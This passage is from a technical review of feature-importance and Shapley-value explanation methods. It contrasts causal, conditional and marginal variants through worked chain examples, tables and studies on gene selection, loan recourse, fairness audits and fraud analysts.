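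In the chain, the do-Shapley values for the input (1, 2, 3) are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6, the same as the conditional Shapley values of the best predictor, x₃. In the reversed chain, where X₃ is the only cause of Y, they are 0, 0 and 3, the same as that predictor's marginal Shapley values. Conditional and marginal Shapley values therefore each give the right causal answer for one of the two graphs, but an analyst cannot determine from the data which graph applies.

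The values add up to 3 because that is the expected outcome for this individual. If the actual outcome was 3.4, the remaining 0.4 comes from the noise term U_Y. Parafita and colleagues prove that adding the noise as an extra player doesn't change the other values if the noise is additive and Y shares no hidden cause with the features.

These values used to be hard to compute. The original method needs a separate formula for each coalition, and models to estimate the terms in it. Parafita and colleagues instead train a single SCM that follows the known graph, then edit its equations and simulate each intervention. If the graph and the data distribution determine the effect, any SCM that matches both will give the right answer. In a nonlinear simulation that they repeated 30 times, flexible SCMs came closest to the true values, while a linear SCM did not fit the data well and was less accurate.

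Recognizing coalitions that must have the same value also saves time. In the chain, setting X₁ and X₂ has the same effect on Y as setting only X₂, so the eight coalitions have four distinct values. On random graphs with up to 20 features, this made the computation about ten times faster than evaluating every coalition from scratch, and twice as fast as only storing results for reuse. The gain was smaller with 100 features, where explaining one individual took 21 minutes instead of 26.

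*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* likewise groups coalitions into equivalence classes. It also shows that checking the individual features, rather than every coalition, is enough to establish whether the graph and the data determine all the required effects.

### Colliders and misleading signs

In the five-feature example, X₃ has a coefficient of −1/3 even though it is independent of Y. This is because X₄ is a collider, caused by both X₃ and Y, so the two become dependent once X₄ is known. Given X₄, the expected value of Y falls by 6/7 for each additional unit of X₃.

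*cc-Shapley* shows how this can mislead. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Glucose depends on both diabetes and the carbohydrates in the breakfast, but diabetes and the carbohydrates are unrelated. Conditional Shapley values that explain diabetes by glucose and carbohydrates give large breakfasts a negative score, as if they protected against the disease. In a second simulated example, BMI and diabetes both affect blood sugar, so a high BMI gets a negative score even though it raises the risk of diabetes.

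The proposed remedy treats the feature under study differently from the other features in the coalition. It observes the feature but sets the others by intervention:

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

Averaging these differences with the usual Shapley weights gives the cc-Shapley value ("cc" stands for causal context). An intervention on glucose removes the arrows into it, so glucose no longer links breakfast to diabetes, and breakfast gets a value of zero. The paper proves that every feature the graph separates from Y also gets zero.

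The paper tested the idea on 3,000 random linear SCMs with eight features each. It measured how strongly X₁ predicted Y on its own, after observing X₂, and after intervening on X₂. When X₂ acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient of X₁ substantially, while intervening on it left the coefficient unchanged. The analysis used the DirectLiNGAM algorithm to infer the graph from the data, which was possible because the noise was not Gaussian.

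However, cc-Shapley values do not measure how intervening on a feature would change Y. Glucose gets a high score because it is a good sign of diabetes, although lowering it for the test would not cure the disease. In the five-feature example, X₅ would also keep its credit. The paper presents this as an advantage over do-Shapley values, which are zero for every feature when all of them are effects of the target. Those zeros are appropriate when looking for a treatment, but not when looking for a diagnostic test.

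### Gradients along causal paths

Methods based on Shapley values become slow with many features. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) adapts integrated gradients, a faster method for differentiable models. The ordinary version moves all inputs in a straight line from a baseline to their actual values and adds up how much each input contributes to the change in output along the way. With a baseline of zero, the individual (1, 2, 3) in the chain gets the marginal values 0, 1 and 1.5.

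The causal version splits each feature's movement into a part that its direct causes predict and a remainder, and credits the predicted part to those causes. X₁ predicts 1 of the 2 units of X₂, and X₂ predicts 2 of the 3 units of X₃, so the scores for X₁, X₂ and X₃ become 0.5, 1.5 and 0.5. If the method also follows paths of two arrows, X₁ gets credit for its effect through X₂ and X₃, and the scores are 1, 1 and 0.5, the same as the asymmetric Shapley values.

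In simulations, Michiels and colleagues compared several methods with the exact effects of interventions on the model's output, as in the third row of the five-feature table. For features without causes of their own, their method ranked the effects almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values ranked them nearly as well but were much slower to compute, while conditional Shapley values and ordinary integrated gradients did considerably worse. Both causal methods used the true equations, so the comparison did not include errors in estimating them.

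They then applied the method to gene expression data from cells stimulated with interferon, using a graph from a database of known gene regulation. The causal method ranked the regulators that respond to interferon higher than the standard methods did, with an enrichment score two to three times as large. The standard methods were better at finding the genes whose activity changed most, as expected, because the causal method moves credit from those genes to their regulators.

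### When nobody knows the graph

Most of these methods require the causal graph, which analysts rarely have. Frye and colleagues call a fully known causal model "exceedingly rare" in machine learning, where data sets often have hundreds or thousands of features. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) raises the same problem for causal dependence plots. Parafita and colleagues used common sense to draw the graph for one of their demonstrations, on diabetes, and caution that the demonstration's medical conclusions may not be rigorous.

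One reply is that when the question is causal, leaving out the graph still involves causal assumptions. As Flaxman, Carr and colleagues point out in *FADO* (2026), someone who uses marginal Shapley values to choose an intervention is relying on a graph without arrows between the features. Such a graph is often less plausible than a roughly sketched one. This reply doesn't apply to someone who only wants to know what the model uses.

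Frye et al. and Heskes et al. also reply that a partial order is enough. The analyst sorts the features into groups and orders the groups. For causal Shapley values, the analyst must also decide whether the features in each group affect one another or share a hidden cause. The software package *shapr* computes both kinds of values from this information.

We can test this reply on the chain. If the analyst knows that X₁ comes first but not how X₂ and X₃ are related, the causal Shapley values for (1, 2, 3) are as follows.

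| What the analyst assumes | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct graph | 0.42 | 1.17 | 0.92 |
| X₁ first, X₂ and X₃ affect each other | 0.38 | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| X₁ first, X₂ and X₃ share a hidden cause | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| The reversed chain | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

With only the partial order, the score of X₁ is roughly right, but the order of X₂ and X₃ is reversed. Partial knowledge of the graph supports conclusions only about the part it covers. Assuming the wrong causal direction is worse than assuming none, because X₁ then gets no credit.

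Michiels and colleagues found a similar pattern when they deliberately introduced errors into their graphs. Removing or reversing arrows made the results worse, while adding false arrows did almost no harm. Their method estimates the strength of each arrow from the data, so it can give a false one little weight. An analyst using this method should therefore probably include an arrow if they are sure of its direction but unsure whether it exists.

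Another option is to infer the causal structure from the data. FADO does this without producing a graph. To build it, Flaxman and colleagues trained a neural network on millions of rows of synthetic data from random SCMs whose intervention effects they could calculate. Given a new dataset, the network estimates how much raising each feature from one standard deviation below its mean to one above would change Y. The table below shows the correlation between estimated and true effects for 500 new SCMs of each type, with five features each. LiNGAM is the algorithm that *cc-Shapley* used to find its graphs.

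| Method | Linear, Gaussian noise | Linear, other noise | Hidden common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| LiNGAM | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| FADO | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

LiNGAM is essentially perfect when its assumptions hold, but worse than SHAP when the noise is Gaussian. The direction of the arrows generally can't be determined from linear Gaussian data, and this limit applies to FADO too. FADO averages over all the SCMs that fit the data, weighting each by how common it was in training. If the chain and the reversed chain were the only candidates and equally common, it would estimate that raising X₁ by one unit raises Y by half a unit. The true effect is one unit in the chain and zero in the reversed chain, so the estimate would be wrong in both. FADO's higher correlation in the Gaussian column reflects good guesses on average. Using each feature's correlation with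 Y already reaches 0.62.

FADO also failed a simpler test. Flaxman and colleagues took data from a randomized marketing experiment and added a column that was the outcome plus noise. Changing this column could not affect the outcome, but FADO gave it a large effect of 1.03 standard deviations and gave almost none to the email that the experiment had tested. SHAP also ranked the added column first. An analyst who knew that the column was recorded after the outcome could have excluded it without drawing the rest of the graph.

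## From importance scores to claims about the data-generating process

Scientists often train models to learn about the world. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, König and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this goal, scientific inference, from model audit. Auditors care about the model itself, including its behavior on unrealistic inputs, whereas scientists care about a property of the model only if it corresponds to something in the phenomenon they are studying.

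Freiesleben and colleagues use the example of how students' math grades relate to their grades in Portuguese. In a simple linear regression, the slope of 0.77 means that a Portuguese grade one point higher goes with a math grade 0.77 points higher on average. A neural network that uses all the available features has a mean squared error of 8.9 on test data, compared with 16.0 for the regression, but none of its weights can be interpreted this way. They propose querying the network as a whole instead.

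What a model can reveal in this way depends on its loss function. Given the features, the best possible model outputs the target's expected value under squared error, its median under absolute error, and the probability of each possible outcome under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers that output probabilities. If the answer to a scientific question can be computed from the best possible model and the distribution of the features, a nearly optimal model should give a nearly correct answer. For the grades, averaging the network's predictions over students with the same Portuguese grade estimates the expected value of the target given that grade alone.

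In the chain example, this works for two of the three features even though f = 0.5·x₂ + 0.5·x₃ is not the best predictor. Given X₁ or X₂ alone, the average prediction equals the average of Y. Given X₃ alone, the average prediction is (5/6)x₃, while the average of Y is x₃. The model's error comes from the noise term U₃, and only X₃ carries information about U₃.

### Five kinds of irrelevance

Raskutti and colleagues approach the problem from the other end, by asking what it would mean for a feature not to matter. They define five kinds of irrelevance:

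- Functional: the prediction function does not depend on the feature.
- Marginal statistical: the feature is independent of the target.
- Conditional statistical: the feature is independent of the target once all the other features are known.
- Risk-based: leaving out the feature does not raise the lowest expected loss that a chosen class of models can reach.
- Causal: setting the feature to a different value does not change the distribution of the target.

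The table applies these definitions to the chain.

| Kind of irrelevance | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional, for f | irrelevant | relevant | relevant |
| Marginal statistical | relevant | relevant | relevant |
| Conditional statistical | irrelevant | irrelevant | relevant |
| Risk-based, for linear models and squared error | irrelevant | irrelevant | relevant |
| Causal | relevant | relevant | relevant |
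| Causal, in the reversed chain | irrelevant | irrelevant | relevant |

In the original chain, X₁ is a cause of Y even though f ignores it and it adds nothing to a prediction that already uses X₃. Concluding from a CFI of zero that X₁ has no effect on Y would be correct only in the reversed chain.

### Conditions under which the definitions agree

Raskutti and colleagues prove several results about when one kind of irrelevance implies another. Functional and conditional irrelevance agree for a target that is an exact, smooth function of the features, unless some features are redundant, such as two that are always equal. Noise in the target can also make the two definitions disagree. In one of their simulations, some features shift the average of Y and others change only its spread. The function that gives the average does not depend on the spread features, but knowing them still helps to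 predict how far Y will be from its average. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that noise independent of the features does not cause this disagreement.

Risk-based and conditional irrelevance agree only if the class of models is rich enough to contain the best predictor both with and without the feature. Suppose X₁ is uniform between −1 and 1, X₂ = X₁² and Y = X₂. X₂ adds no information once X₁ is known. But a linear model with both features predicts Y perfectly, while the best linear model with only X₁ always predicts 1/3 and has a mean squared error of 4/45 (about 0.09). X₂ is therefore relevant in the risk-based sense if the class contains only linear models, but not if it also contains quadratic ones. The loss must also be sensitive to the whole distribution of the target. Under squared error, a feature that changes only the spread of Y is irrelevant in the risk-based sense.

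Marginal and causal irrelevance are equivalent if the feature's values are randomized, as when a coin flip determines which patients get a drug. Without randomization, a hidden common cause can make them differ. In another simulation, hidden variables determine Y, and the features are noisy copies of these variables. Each feature correlates with Y, but changing it has no effect on Y.

Making a feature independent of the others, for example by randomizing it, does not make marginal and conditional irrelevance equivalent. If such a feature adds nothing once the others are known, it is also independent of the target, but the converse can fail when features interact. For example, let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coin flips, and let Y be 1 if exactly one of them is heads and 0 otherwise. Each coin alone gives no information about Y, but together they determine it.

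By the definition above, each coin is also causally irrelevant, because fixing one leaves Y equally likely to be 0 or 1. Yet Raskutti and colleagues list such features as causally relevant in the summary of their simulations, which contradicts both their definition and their result on randomization. A definition that also allowed interventions on the other features would count both coins as causes.

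### What a score of zero establishes

Raskutti and colleagues distinguish the kind of irrelevance a method targets, which always gives a score of zero, from the kind that can be inferred from a score of zero. Correlation, for instance, targets marginal irrelevance, because a feature X that is independent of the outcome Y always has zero correlation with it. But the correlation is also zero if X is standard normal and Y = X², so zero correlation does not prove independence. Mutual information measures dependence of any form and is zero only if X and Y are independent.

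Many explanation methods offer a similar one-way guarantee. Integrated gradients give zero to any input the function ignores, but can also give zero to an input that first raises and then lowers the output along the path from the baseline. Causal Shapley values can also be zero when a feature's positive contributions to some coalitions cancel its negative contributions to others. Refitting is an exception. With unlimited data and the best model in the class, its score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant in the risk-based sense. SAGE also measures predictive loss, but can give a positive score to a feature the full model doesn't need, as it does for X₁ in the chain.

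To see how much this matters in practice, they simulated ten kinds of data, each with six structured features and twelve pure noise features. They measured the share of total importance that each method gave to features irrelevant under each definition. For methods that explain a prediction function, they used the true function, so errors in a fitted model could not affect the results.

On data from chains like ours, SAGE assigned more importance to the redundant early links than any other method. When the function used pairs of nearly identical features, refitting gave almost no importance to either member of a pair, and estimation error made their scores hard to distinguish from those of noise. PFI and integrated gradients gave high scores to both members. Knockoffs could distinguish real predictors from highly correlated proxies, and did so better as the sample grew from 50 to 5,000 rows.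 Refitting can in principle detect features that matter only through interactions, but it failed here because the refitted models did not learn the interactions well enough.

A score based on the variance of the partial dependence plot did well on interactions, which is surprising because the exact plots are flat in these simulations. The likely explanation is how success was measured. When the score is computed on the true function, a feature that the function ignores gets a variance of exactly zero, so tiny sampling errors in the other features' plots are enough for a perfect result. The score would probably do less well on a fitted model.

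Another comparison of methods used 461 tumor samples with 300 molecular features and a random forest trained to distinguish two types of tumor. Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and knockoffs both ranked one microRNA highly, although its partial dependence plot was nearly flat. Integrated gradients gave the protein beta-catenin a high score, but knockoffs gave no evidence that it adds information beyond the other features. Either molecule might be worth an experiment, but a biologist looking for a marker that no other measurement can replace would choose the microRNA, while one interested in what drives the forest's predictions would choose beta-catenin.

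### Rules for inferring dependence

Raskutti and colleagues do not include PFI in their table of guarantees. Ewald and colleagues cover PFI, CFI, refitting and SAGE in their guide, and derive what a zero or non-zero score implies about dependence between a feature and the target. In the table below, "optimal" means the model is the best possible predictor under squared error or cross-entropy.

| Score | Dependence it concerns | Non-zero implies dependence if | Zero implies independence if |
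|---|---|---|---|
| PFI | feature and target | the feature is independent of the others given the target | the feature is also independent of the others overall, and the model is optimal under cross-entropy |
| Marginal SAGE, alone | feature and target | the feature is independent of the others and the model is optimal | the same holds, under cross-entropy |
| Conditional SAGE, alone | feature and target | the model is optimal | the model is optimal under cross-entropy |
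| CFI | feature and target, given all other features | always | the model is optimal under cross-entropy |
| Refitting | feature and target, given all other features | both models are optimal | both models are optimal under cross-entropy |
| Conditional SAGE value | feature and target, given at least one subset of the others | the model is optimal | the model is optimal under cross-entropy |

CFI has the simplest rule, which is that a non-zero score proves the feature and the target are dependent given the other features. If they were conditionally independent, a draw from the feature's conditional distribution would relate to the target and the other features exactly as the real value does, so replacing the real value with the draw could not change the expected loss, however bad the model is. The rule assumes an exact score, because the estimation problems described earlier can also produce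 a non-zero value.

The other rules for non-zero scores need stronger assumptions. Suppose X₁ and the target are independent standard normal variables, and the model predicts x₁. Using x₁ raises the squared error from 1 to 2, so the conditional SAGE value function is −1 despite their independence. Refitting has the same problem, which is why X₁ and X₂ in the chain scored −0.25 when we compared the refitted models with f.

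The rule for PFI requires the feature to be independent of the others given the target. It is not enough for the features to be independent overall. In the coin example, a perfect model has an error of zero, and shuffling either coin makes it wrong half the time, so the PFI is 1/2 under squared error even though each coin is independent of Y. Whenever two features both cause the target, the target is a collider, and the rule usually supports no conclusion. The rule is better suited to features that are separate effects of the target, such as symptoms that are related only because the same disease causes them.

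A score of zero is harder to interpret because even an optimal model under squared error does not use features that affect only the spread of the target. An optimal model under cross-entropy would use them because it represents the whole distribution. This difference disappears when the target has only two values, because the expected value then determines the distribution.

Ewald and colleagues illustrate the rules with data on daily bike rentals. PFI and refitting ranked the features of a random forest differently. They conclude from the refitting scores that at least the weather, season, temperature, month, wind speed and day of the week carry information about rentals that the other features do not. This follows only if both the original and the refitted forests are close to optimal. They also point out that an analyst can test directly whether a single feature is associated with the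 target, without explaining a model.

### PFI as a squared causal effect

Under different assumptions, the PFI of 1/2 in the coin example is informative. Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2025), in *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models*, study the PFI of the true function E[Y | X=x] under squared error. Suppose that, given the other features, the feature's value is unrelated to what Y would be under each possible intervention on it, and that all its values remain possible. They prove that PFI then equals an average squared causal effect:

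PFI = E[(E[Y_x | Z] − E[Y_x* | Z])²]

Here Z stands for the other features, x is an individual's actual value, x* is an independent draw from the feature's distribution, and Y_x is the value Y would have if we set the feature to x.

Changing X₁ from tails to heads raises Y by 1 if X₂ is tails and lowers it by 1 if X₂ is heads. The average effect is zero, but the squared effect is 1 in both cases. Since x and x* differ half the time, the formula gives 1/2. PFI therefore detects the effect of X₁ even though the correlation and the average causal effect are both zero.

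In the chain, the true function is x₃, so the PFI of X₃ is the mean squared difference between two independent draws of X₃, which is 6. This is the correct squared effect of X₃ on Y, because setting X₃ to a new value changes Y by the same amount as it changes X₃. The formula does not apply to X₁, because the other features include variables that X₁ affects. X₁ has a PFI of zero although it causes Y.

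The result also concerns the true function, which analysts can only approximate. Khan and colleagues find that the usual estimate is biased when features are highly correlated, because the fitted model has to extrapolate.

### Error in the fitted model

Most of these rules assume a nearly optimal model. The boosted trees that Molnar and colleagues trained on 20 noise features were far from optimal, because the training set was small and the trees overfitted. Anyone who read their marginal SHAP values as evidence about the target, and not just about the trees, would have inferred relationships that do not exist. The PFI scores on test data were near zero, correctly indicating that the features were unrelated to the target. Computing PFI on the training data would not prevent the same mistake, because an overfitted model relies on the noise features to reproduce the targets it has memorized.

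A model can also miss real relationships. In a second example, the target was X₁² + X₂ − 5·X₁·X₂ plus noise. A linear model had a high error on both training and test data, and its partial dependence plots were straight lines. A random forest had a low training error but a much higher test error, and its plots were jagged. A support vector machine did well on both training and test data, and its plots were the closest to the true ones.

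Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, make this comparison precise. They define the correct plot or score as the one we would get by applying the same method to the true function E[Y | X=x]. An estimate can differ from it for three reasons:

- Learner bias: the training procedure is wrong on average, for example because it fits straight lines to a curve.
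- Learner variance: a different training sample would have produced a different model.
- Monte Carlo error: the explanation averages over a limited number of rows.

In the chain, X₃ has a CFI of 2 under the true function but 1 under f. If f were the typical result of training, this gap would be learner bias, and estimating f's CFI on more data would not reduce it.

If the training procedure is right on average at every input, the partial dependence plots are also right on average. For feature importance under squared error, Molnar and colleagues prove this only for CFI. Variance in the fitted model adds to the loss both before and after a feature is replaced. CFI draws realistic replacements, so the two additions are equal and cancel. Under PFI they may not cancel, because its replacements can create inputs away from the training data, where fitted models vary more, as Hooker and Mentch's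 neural networks did.

### Refitting to measure uncertainty

An interval from a single model accounts only for Monte Carlo error. Molnar and colleagues therefore recommend training about 15 models on different samples and averaging their explanations. They tested the resulting 95% intervals for PFI and partial dependence in 10,000 repetitions of each simulation, with linear models, decision trees and random forests. When each model had fresh data, the intervals contained the procedure's expected result about 95% of the time.

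Researchers usually have only one data set, though, and have to resample it. The 15 models then share much of their data and resemble one another more than independent models would. Without a correction, the intervals for PFI contained the expected score in only 21% to 68% of cases, depending on the setting. The correction adds the ratio of test rows to training rows to the factor 1/15 in the variance formula. With 63.2% of the data used for training, this makes the intervals about three times as wide. The corrected intervals contained the expected score in 59% to 99% of cases, which is much better but still unreliable, especially for linear models.

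They applied the method to 918 patients, using random forests to predict heart disease and conditional sampling to keep the inputs realistic. A single forest ranked cholesterol among the most important features. When they averaged over 15 forests, sex and a measurement from an exercise test ranked higher. Only two features, the slope of a segment of the electrocardiogram and the type of chest pain, had intervals that excluded zero. The single forest's plot for age had a bump at around 50 that became smoother after averaging, so the bump was probably at least partly an accident of training.

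These intervals still don't account for learner bias. In the simulations with a curved target, the linear models' intervals had 95% coverage with fresh data, but they covered the average result of fitting linear models, not the correct score. The intervals also don't account for errors in the conditional sampler, which has to be trained on the same patients.

Refitting one kind of model also does not show how much the result depends on the choice of model. Ewald and colleagues describe methods that report the range of a feature's importance across many models that predict about equally well. For two nearly identical features, each range would extend down to about zero, because a model can predict well without one if it uses the other. Such a wide range means that accuracy alone cannot determine which of the two features the target depends on.

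## Which question an application asks

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice of value function depends on the application, particularly on whether someone wants to understand one model or the process behind the data. They illustrate each case with an experiment, and they think most people who ask for an explanation want to understand the model. Other researchers often recommend one value function for nearly every purpose. Janzing and colleagues recommend the marginal expectation, and Frye and colleagues recommend the conditional one.

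### Explaining a rejected loan

In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues considered a bank whose rejected applicants want to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict whether a borrower would default. They then ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them in that order with the population average, and recorded the predicted log odds of default after each replacement. The log odds fell much further when they ranked the features by marginal Shapley values than by conditional ones.

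Chen and colleagues' test could not have favored conditional values, because the log odds of a logistic regression are a linear function of the features. Replacing feature j with its average lowers the log odds by βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), which is the feature's marginal Shapley value. Replacing the features with the largest marginal values first therefore gives the largest possible fall at every step, which is the reason Chen and colleagues give for their result.

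The test also assumes that an applicant can change one feature while all the others stay the same. One number on a form can be changed by itself, but a change in an applicant's life often affects several features. Someone who takes a better-paid job may also move house and pay off other debts. Applicants also can't change their age to the average.

In the chain example, f = 0.5·x₂ + 0.5·x₃ predicts 1 for an individual with x = (2, 1, 1). The marginal Shapley values are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the conditional ones are about 0.74, 0.11 and 0.15. The conditional ranking puts X₁ first, even though replacing x₁ with its average of 0 doesn't change the prediction. The table compares these results with what would happen if the individual really lowered each feature to 0 and all the noise terms stayed the same.

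| Feature lowered to 0 | Fall in prediction if only the input changes | Fall after a real change, chain | Fall after a real change, reversed chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| X₂ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| X₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 |

In the original chain, X₁ is the best feature to change, although its marginal value is zero. Changing it in the reversed chain is useless, even though its conditional value is the highest. Chen and colleagues treat why the bank's model rejected an applicant and what the applicant should do about it as a single question. Answering the first requires an explanation that is true to the model, while answering the second requires causal knowledge of the effects of real changes.

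### Searching for genes

The second experiment concerns biologists who want to know which genes determine how a cancer responds to drugs. Chen and colleagues took real gene expression data from patients with acute myeloid leukemia and picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random. They then simulated a drug response by summing the expression of these genes and adding random noise, so they knew which genes were causal. They trained a lasso model on the data, ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, and counted how many causal genes appeared near the top.

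Conditional values found more of the causal genes than marginal values did, at every position in the ranking. The lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, and it may pick the wrong one. Marginal values then give the causal gene no credit, while conditional values give it some. Conditional values also credit genes that merely correlate with the causal one, but in this simulation the benefit outweighed the harm. This is why Chen and colleagues doubt that sensitivity is always desirable.

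However, Chen and colleagues got a similar benefit much faster by using marginal values with an elastic net instead of a lasso. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proposed this form of linear regression for data with many more features than rows, and found that strongly correlated features tend to enter or leave the model together. Marginal values recovered more causal genes from the elastic net than from the lasso, and Chen and colleagues report that this worked about as well as conditional values for the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while estimating the matrices for the conditional values took six hours on a laptop.

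The lasso and the elastic net penalize large coefficients differently. Suppose two features are always equal and together need a total coefficient of 1. The lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is 1 for the models x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2, so the penalty doesn't favor any of them. The elastic net adds a penalty on the squared coefficients, which sum to 1 for the first two models but only 0.5 for the third. Fitting the elastic net therefore gives (x₁ + x₂)/2, and for that model the marginal and conditional Shapley values are the same. The explanation spreads the credit because the model uses both features, so it is still true to the model.

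If we fit a linear model to the chain and penalize only the squared coefficients, how far the credit spreads depends on the strength of the penalty.

| Weight of the penalty | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

Without a penalty, only X₃ gets credit. A stronger penalty shrinks the total credit but gives X₁ and X₂ a larger share of it. This helps if the goal is to list candidates for further study and X₁ or X₂ might be a cause of Y, as in the original chain. In the reversed chain, neither affects Y, so the penalty adds two false leads to the list.

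Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, found that this choice can change which genes a study reports. Bensmail trained 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumors from normal tissue, using 100 strengths of the squared penalty on each of 100 splits of the data. Strongly and weakly penalized models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked genes differently. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits for strongly penalized models and in none for weakly penalized ones. CCK was among the top 50 in 2 splits for strongly penalized models and in 87 for weakly penalized ones.

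Researchers often try a range of penalties and average the explanations, but the result still depends on the penalties they choose. In Bensmail's simulations of this practice, the reported list of 50 genes shared 41 with one of the fitted models, and which model depended mostly on the middle of the range tried. Nobody knows which of these genes are causal, so the study can't establish which penalty is best. But two research groups could report different biology even if their models were equally accurate.

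### Fairness audits

Someone who audits a model for discrimination may want to know whether it uses a protected attribute, such as race or sex, or whether its decisions differ between groups. Removing the attribute from the inputs ensures that the model does not use it, but decisions can still differ between groups. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls this approach naive because other features can act as proxies for the attribute. If X₁ in the chain is the protected attribute, its marginal Shapley value will be zero, but its conditional value usually will not.

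Fairness also has more than two definitions. Raskutti and colleagues match common definitions to the kinds of irrelevance described in the previous section, applied to the protected attribute. The table applies their scheme to f, with X₁ as the protected attribute.

| Definition of fairness | Requirement | Chain | Reversed chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual fairness | a small change in the attribute alone does not change the prediction | met | met |
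| Demographic parity | the prediction is independent of the attribute | violated | violated |
| Equalized odds | the prediction is independent of the attribute given the true outcome | violated | violated |
| Proxy fairness | no other feature adds information about the attribute once the rest are known | violated by X₂ | violated by X₂ |
| Counterfactual fairness | intervening on the attribute does not change the distribution of predictions | violated | met |

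Whether the model passes therefore depends on the definition and, for counterfactual fairness, also on the causal graph. X₃ is correlated with X₁ but is not a proxy in this sense, because it adds no information about X₁ once X₂ is known.

The conditional Shapley value of the protected attribute can fail as a test of demographic parity, as Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) show in *Beyond Demographic Parity*. In their example, X₁ is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, the protected attribute is X₁², and the model's output is proportional to x₁. Suppose the output is x₁ itself. One group then has scores of −1 and 1, and the other has scores of −2 and 2. Both groups average 0, so learning someone's group does not change the expected prediction, and the attribute's conditional Shapley value is zero for everybody. Its marginal value is also zero because the model does not use it. But a lender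 that approved everyone with a score above 1.5 would approve half of the second group and nobody in the first.

Mougan and colleagues propose examining the explanations of the other features instead. Under their definition, a model treats groups equally if the Shapley values of its features, taken together, are independent of the protected attribute. To test this, they train a second classifier, the "inspector", to guess a person's group from the Shapley values for that person's prediction. If the inspector does better than chance, the model fails.

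Comparing Shapley values between groups can detect differences that cancel out in the prediction. Suppose a model adds two features. In one group the first feature is usually around 2 and the second around −2, and in the other group it is the other way round. The predictions can then have the same distribution in both groups, even though the group can be identified from the Shapley values almost every time. Something similar happened with a model that used US census data to predict whether young adults had stayed at the same address for a year. Ferrara reports that a classifier distinguishing Asian from mixed-race people scored 0.51 using the model's predictions and 0.75 using the explanations, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

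The definition is very strict, however. In a linear model, the marginal Shapley values are independent of the protected attribute only if the model's features, taken together, are also independent of it. A lender that considers income would fail the test whenever incomes differ between groups, even if it applied the same rule to everyone. The test cannot determine whether that counts as unequal treatment, which is a moral and legal question.

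Ferrara also tests whether the choice of value function affects the inspector. On four census tasks with linear models, the inspector's score was the same with marginal and conditional values to about one part in a million. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because for linear models and Gaussian features, both kinds of value are linear functions of the features. A linear inspector can usually extract the same information from either, even if the values themselves differ a lot. Those differences would still affect an auditor who reads the individual values.

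According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), an audit of a single model is close to a coin flip if a proxy is highly correlated with an unprotected feature of similar importance, because retraining can change how the two rank. With a different random seed, zip code might drop from third to eighth while income moves up to third. The paper recommends training many models and averaging their explanations. That makes sense for auditing a training procedure, but not a model that a bank already uses. If the bank's model relies on zip code, that affects its applicants even if a model trained with another seed would not.

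### A study with fraud analysts

All of these arguments depend on users benefiting from the right kind of explanation. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested this on 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts. Together they reviewed 3,735 cases from five data sets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and the person's data, usually with a chart of the four features that had the largest Shapley values. They decided whether the case was a risk, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

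The study compared eight kinds of Shapley value, assigned at random, with showing no explanation. The table gives odds ratios and standard errors for three of them. An odds ratio above 1 means better accuracy or higher confidence than without an explanation. Clarity is instead compared with that of the average explanation.

| Kind of Shapley value | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
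| Marginal | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 1.11 ± 0.14 | 1.18 ± 0.14 |
| Marginal, with each missing feature drawn separately | 1.19 ± 0.23 | 1.20 ± 0.16 | 1.52 ± 0.19 |
| Conditional | 0.99 ± 0.19 | 1.58 ± 0.20 | 1.23 ± 0.14 |

None of the eight kinds of explanation reliably improved accuracy. Conditional values made participants more confident but not more accurate, which the paper describes as a risk of automation bias, or too much trust in a machine's output. The version that draws each missing feature separately was the clearest. The paper suggests that people may find explanations that are true to the model easier to understand, but ordinary marginal values are also true to the model and were no clearer than conditional ones.

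The standard errors do not rule out moderate effects on accuracy. For conditional values, the data are compatible with odds ratios from about 0.7 to 1.4. Approximation errors may also explain some of the difference in results between marginal and conditional values. To produce explanations quickly, the study used neural networks trained to imitate slower Shapley calculations. The networks agreed with the slower calculation on the most important feature in 80% of cases for marginal values, but only 63% for conditional values.

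The task may also explain why accuracy did not improve. Participants had to judge whether a case was risky, and they already had the risk score and the data. Knowing which features raised the score does not directly show whether the score is wrong. The study did not test the task of an auditor who has to find out what the model uses.

The study also found that standard computer-based measures of explanation quality did not predict what people thought. For example, participants were less confident when they saw explanations that concentrate the credit on a few features, although these are supposed to be easier to use. The paper recommends using such measures to debug explanation methods, but not as a substitute for testing the methods on people.

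### Explaining a model without access to it

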